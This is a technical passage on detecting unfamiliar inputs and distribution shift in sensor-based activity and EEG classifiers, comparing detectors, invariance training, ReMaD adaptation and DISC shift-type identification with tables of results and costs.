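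Signal in the Noise, the generative detector, rejects unfamiliar recordings at a threshold chosen to reject 1% of familiar ones. A second test uses familiar validation data to convert softmax confidence into an estimated probability that the answer is right. The classifier answers only if the recording passes the first test and this probability is at least 60%. In the mixed data, half of the recordings are sampled at 200 Hz instead of the expected 100 Hz.

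| Tests | Familiar: answered | Familiar: accuracy | Mixed: answered | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The share of recordings answered fell to 43.7%, mostly because the combined system rejected altered recordings, as intended. It answered 86.9% of the familiar recordings and about 0.5% of the altered ones (calculated by subtraction). A system using confidence alone accepted about 90% of the altered recordings, a slightly higher share than of the originals.

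Out of 10,000 mixed recordings, the classifier alone gives 6,750 right answers and 3,250 wrong ones. With both tests it gives about 3,675 right and 695 wrong, so it avoids 2,555 errors but withholds 3,075 right answers. Adding the tests is therefore worthwhile if an error does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a withheld right answer. For familiar recordings alone, the ratio is 1.3. A clinic that can pass withheld cases to a neurologist would probably accept either ratio.

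This pair works better than the cascade's three tests did on running because the two scores respond to different things. Among familiar recordings, the Signal in the Noise score barely predicts which ones the classifier will get wrong, except for the most unusual 1%. Confidence does predict the classifier's errors on familiar recordings, except at its very highest values.

The published combination handles a severe change that Signal in the Noise detects almost perfectly. Many recordings with milder changes, such as a weak high-pass filter, would go undetected, and the detector can also reject new people whom the classifier handles well. A latent-distance score could replace this detector and would need much less computation, but Mahalanobis distance detected the same change in sampling rate far less well.

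### Training the encoder to ignore people

Methods for reducing false alarms on a new owner are often designed to remove personal differences from the features. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to identify the person from the encoder's features, while the encoder learns to produce features that help the activity classifier but make the discriminator fail. If training succeeds, one person's walk produces much the same features as anyone else's.

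*Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the discriminator a task that involves both the activity and the person, to bring different people's versions of the same activity closer together. In tests on one held-out person at a time, the method classified activities better than earlier methods on three datasets and reduced the differences between people performing the same activity.

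This kind of invariance can help detect new classes. *DIVERSIFY* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested both tasks on electrical signals from the forearm muscles of 36 people making hand gestures. The researchers divided the people into four groups, tested on each group in turn and held out one of six gestures. Their method doesn't need labels showing who produced each window of signal. It divides the training data into subsets that differ as much as possible, then trains the encoder adversarially to hide which subset a window came from.

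| Training method | Accuracy on known gestures | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 0.549 | 0.493 |
| DANN (adversarial) | 75.6% | 0.615 | 0.588 |
| CORAL (matches covariances) | 76.5% | 0.614 | 0.643 |
| DIVERSIFY | 86.3% | 0.708 | 0.784 |

The rise from 0.493 to 0.784 is large, and it occurred on new people, where a detector is most likely to confuse an unfamiliar style with an unfamiliar gesture. But the comparison with the other methods is unfair. DANN and CORAL require a group label for each training window, and Lu and colleagues assigned these labels at random. They also tuned the number of groups in their own method on the test data. Only one gesture was held out, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

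Invariance can also reduce accuracy. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that invariance can discard information that helps predict the label, raising error on the training data, and that a partly invariant encoder may do better on a new domain.

### The conflict between invariance and detection

An encoder that ignores differences between people or devices gives the detector less evidence that either has changed. Jaziri and colleagues make the general point that if a model is invariant to the features that a shift alters, its representation cannot reveal the shift.

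The one-dimensional model of new owners shows both effects. A 1% false-alarm rate for new people needed a threshold of 5.76, which caught only 4% of the old owner's running. If training shrinks personal offsets to a quarter of their size and leaves the distance between activities unchanged, the threshold falls to 2.88 and the detector catches 87% of the running.

Before the retraining, the detector would have flagged 99% of windows from a new sensor that moves the old owner's walking by 8 units. If people and sensors alter the signal in the same way, the retraining also shrinks this shift to 2 units and the detector flags only 19% of windows, so the change that repaired another detector has ruined this one.

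Whether that loss matters depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Anthony and colleagues point out that changes in appearance range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible. An encoder should ignore the harmless changes, but if it also ignored the harmful ones, the detector would miss a reason to distrust the model's answer.

#### Training for detection can reduce robustness

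Methods that detect unknown classes can also do worse on known classes that look unfamiliar. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) notes that methods for rejecting unknown classes often reject every unfamiliar input, including known classes from a new domain. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that several leading image detectors of the time had gained detection ability by losing accuracy on known classes with altered appearance. Slight noise alone lowered some detectors' accuracy by about 15%.

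Those detectors train the network to spread its prediction evenly over all K classes when it sees an outside image. Let L be the average training loss for this behaviour on new classes, which reaches its minimum of log K when the prediction is perfectly even. Zhang and colleagues prove that

error on altered known classes ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d,

where C is a constant and d measures how differently networks can behave on altered images and on new classes. As L approaches log K, the middle term disappears and the lower limit on the error rises. If the two kinds of image look alike to the network, d is small, and training it to be unsure about one also makes it unsure about the other.

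The theorem defines error as cross-entropy, which rises when a correct prediction becomes less confident, so the theorem alone doesn't show that accuracy must fall. Its limit is uninformative when d is large. The theorem also applies to softmax scores, not latent distance. But accuracy did fall, and Li and colleagues found similar losses in 2025 when they trained a network on outside images.

Zhang and colleagues propose separating the network's uncertainty about whether an image is familiar from its uncertainty about which class fits best, so that the first can rise without raising the second. They report that the method had the best detection in their comparison and lost no accuracy on altered images. It still needs outside images for training, which for a phone would mean recordings of activities that the product doesn't recognise.

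Ordinary improvements to a classifier's training can also make OOD detection worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found this with training recipes that blend pairs of images, paste part of one image into another, or soften the labels. With the hardest unfamiliar data left out, the particular pairing of network and detector explained about a third of the variation in results, while the type of unfamiliar data explained only 7%. A developer who retrains the encoder for any reason therefore has to choose and test the detector again.

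#### Keeping two representations

The conflict arises when one set of features has to serve both purposes. The domain filter suggests using two encoders, one trained to recognise activities regardless of who performs them and a frozen one that still responds to devices, so that each detector has features suited to its target.

A single encoder could also learn to remove information about the person and keep information about the device, if it were trained against a discriminator that identifies people and given an extra task of predicting the device. This would fail if everyone in the training data carried their own phone, because the person and device labels would then be impossible to separate. None of the studies cited here tested either design on movement data.

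### Adapting after a new domain has appeared

Once the detector has flagged a new device, the developer may want to support it without retraining the encoder. *ReMaD* does this for images:

1. Run a labelled training set from the new domain through a frozen, pretrained encoder.
2. Compute the mean of each class and one shared covariance.
3. Keep the directions with the largest variance until they account for 99% of the total. If variance is spread over many directions, stop at 95%.
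4. Assign each new image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance in those directions, and flag the image if that distance is too large.

The variance counts as widely spread if the last direction needed to reach 95% of the total has more than 1% as much variance as the largest direction. This rule needs no unfamiliar data. The statistics for one dataset take 2 to 6 MB, so a manufacturer could store a separate set for each device model and use the phone's metadata to choose which one to load.

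The paper tested three encoders trained on images and captions. On breast-cancer microscopy, which was new to the encoders, matching images to written labels was 22% to 31% accurate, while the adapted classifiers were 81% to 84% accurate. The comparison mainly shows the value of labelled data, since the matching method used none.

For detection, the fairer comparison is with plain Mahalanobis distance on the same features. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and the unfamiliar images were similar but from other classes, the average AUROC over the three encoders rose only from 0.856 to 0.863. When ImageNet was the familiar data and the unfamiliar images were less similar, it rose from 0.819 to 0.879. On the microscopy images, the gain on similar unfamiliar data was under 0.01. Those unfamiliar images seem to come from other parts of the same medical collection, so the test may measure a change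 of tissue or scanner as much as a new class.

The method needs a labelled dataset from the new domain, so it can run after a domain detector but not replace one. As described earlier, dropping low-variance directions also risks missing a faulty sensor, which may show up only in those directions.

### Reporting the type of shift

The right response to a flag depends on its cause, which can't be determined from a single score. The two-stage systems partly identify the cause. The domain filter separates foreign inputs from possible new classes, and the EEG system separates unfamiliar recordings from difficult ones. The cascade could also help identify causes if it recorded which tests an input failed, but then it would have to run all three tests on every window.

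Jaziri and colleagues designed DISC to identify the type of shift. It adds different amounts of noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove the noise. At each noise level, it compares the noisy and restored versions by several measures, including pixel error, structure and texture. This produces a long list of numbers instead of one score.

DISC was tested on five types of unfamiliar data for each of two familiar datasets. For CIFAR-10, these included mirrored images, images with black patches, and butterflies. The table compares DISC with a combination of ten ordinary scores. A clustering algorithm grouped the images without labels, and a small network learned the types from labelled examples.

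| Familiar data | Method | Type identified without labels | Type identified with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten ordinary scores | 49.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet | Ten ordinary scores | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet | DISC | 47.8% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary scores together did about as well as DISC, so a developer could try combining existing scores before training a generative model. On ImageNet, DISC was much better, but it still misidentified the type of shift in more than a third of cases, despite being trained on labelled examples of every type. A small network of this kind would have to assign an unanticipated shift to one of the types it was trained on. DISC also has to run the generative model at several noise levels, which makes it slower than computing a single score.

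On a phone, metadata can identify a new device more easily and reliably than a detector can. Distinguishing a new owner from a new activity is harder, and the image experiments don't address it.

### Repairs and the shifts they address

The table gives the result before and after each repair. "Untested" means the studies cited here report no result for that combination. The measures differ between rows, so only the change within a cell is meaningful. The rows for the hierarchical classifier of *Hi-OSCAR* and the short recording from a new owner come from earlier sections.

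| Repair | Unseen class | Unseen subject | Unseen dataset or sensor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (uncertainty accuracy, against the best single test) | 77.0% → 78.5% | 73.9% → 71.4% | 70.3% → 80.3% | Up to 3% false alarms; three tests per window |
| Domain filter with nearest neighbour, ResNet-50 (FPR@95) | 64.4% → 64.3% | Untested | 25.8% → 2.5% | A second network for every input |
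| Teacher-guided training with Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 (FPR@95) | 70.1% → 59.1% | Untested | 25.6% → 13.9% | Retraining, with a suitable teacher |
| Signal in the Noise plus confidence (accuracy of answers) | Untested | Untested as a pair | 67.5% → 84.1%, sampling rate only | Answers 43.7% of mixed data; slow scoring |
| Invariance training, DIVERSIFY | AUROC 0.493 → 0.784, on new people | Accuracy 70.1% → 86.3% | Detection untested; may get worse | Retraining; possible loss of device information |
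| *ReMaD* (AUROC, against plain Mahalanobis) | 0.856 → 0.863, CIFAR-100 | Untested | 0.819 → 0.879, ImageNet | A labelled dataset from each new domain |
| Hierarchical classifier (AUROC) | 0.683 → 0.774 | Untested | Untested | Retraining with a tree of activities |
| Short recording from the new owner | Calculated example only | Calculated example only | Untested | A few minutes of the owner's time |
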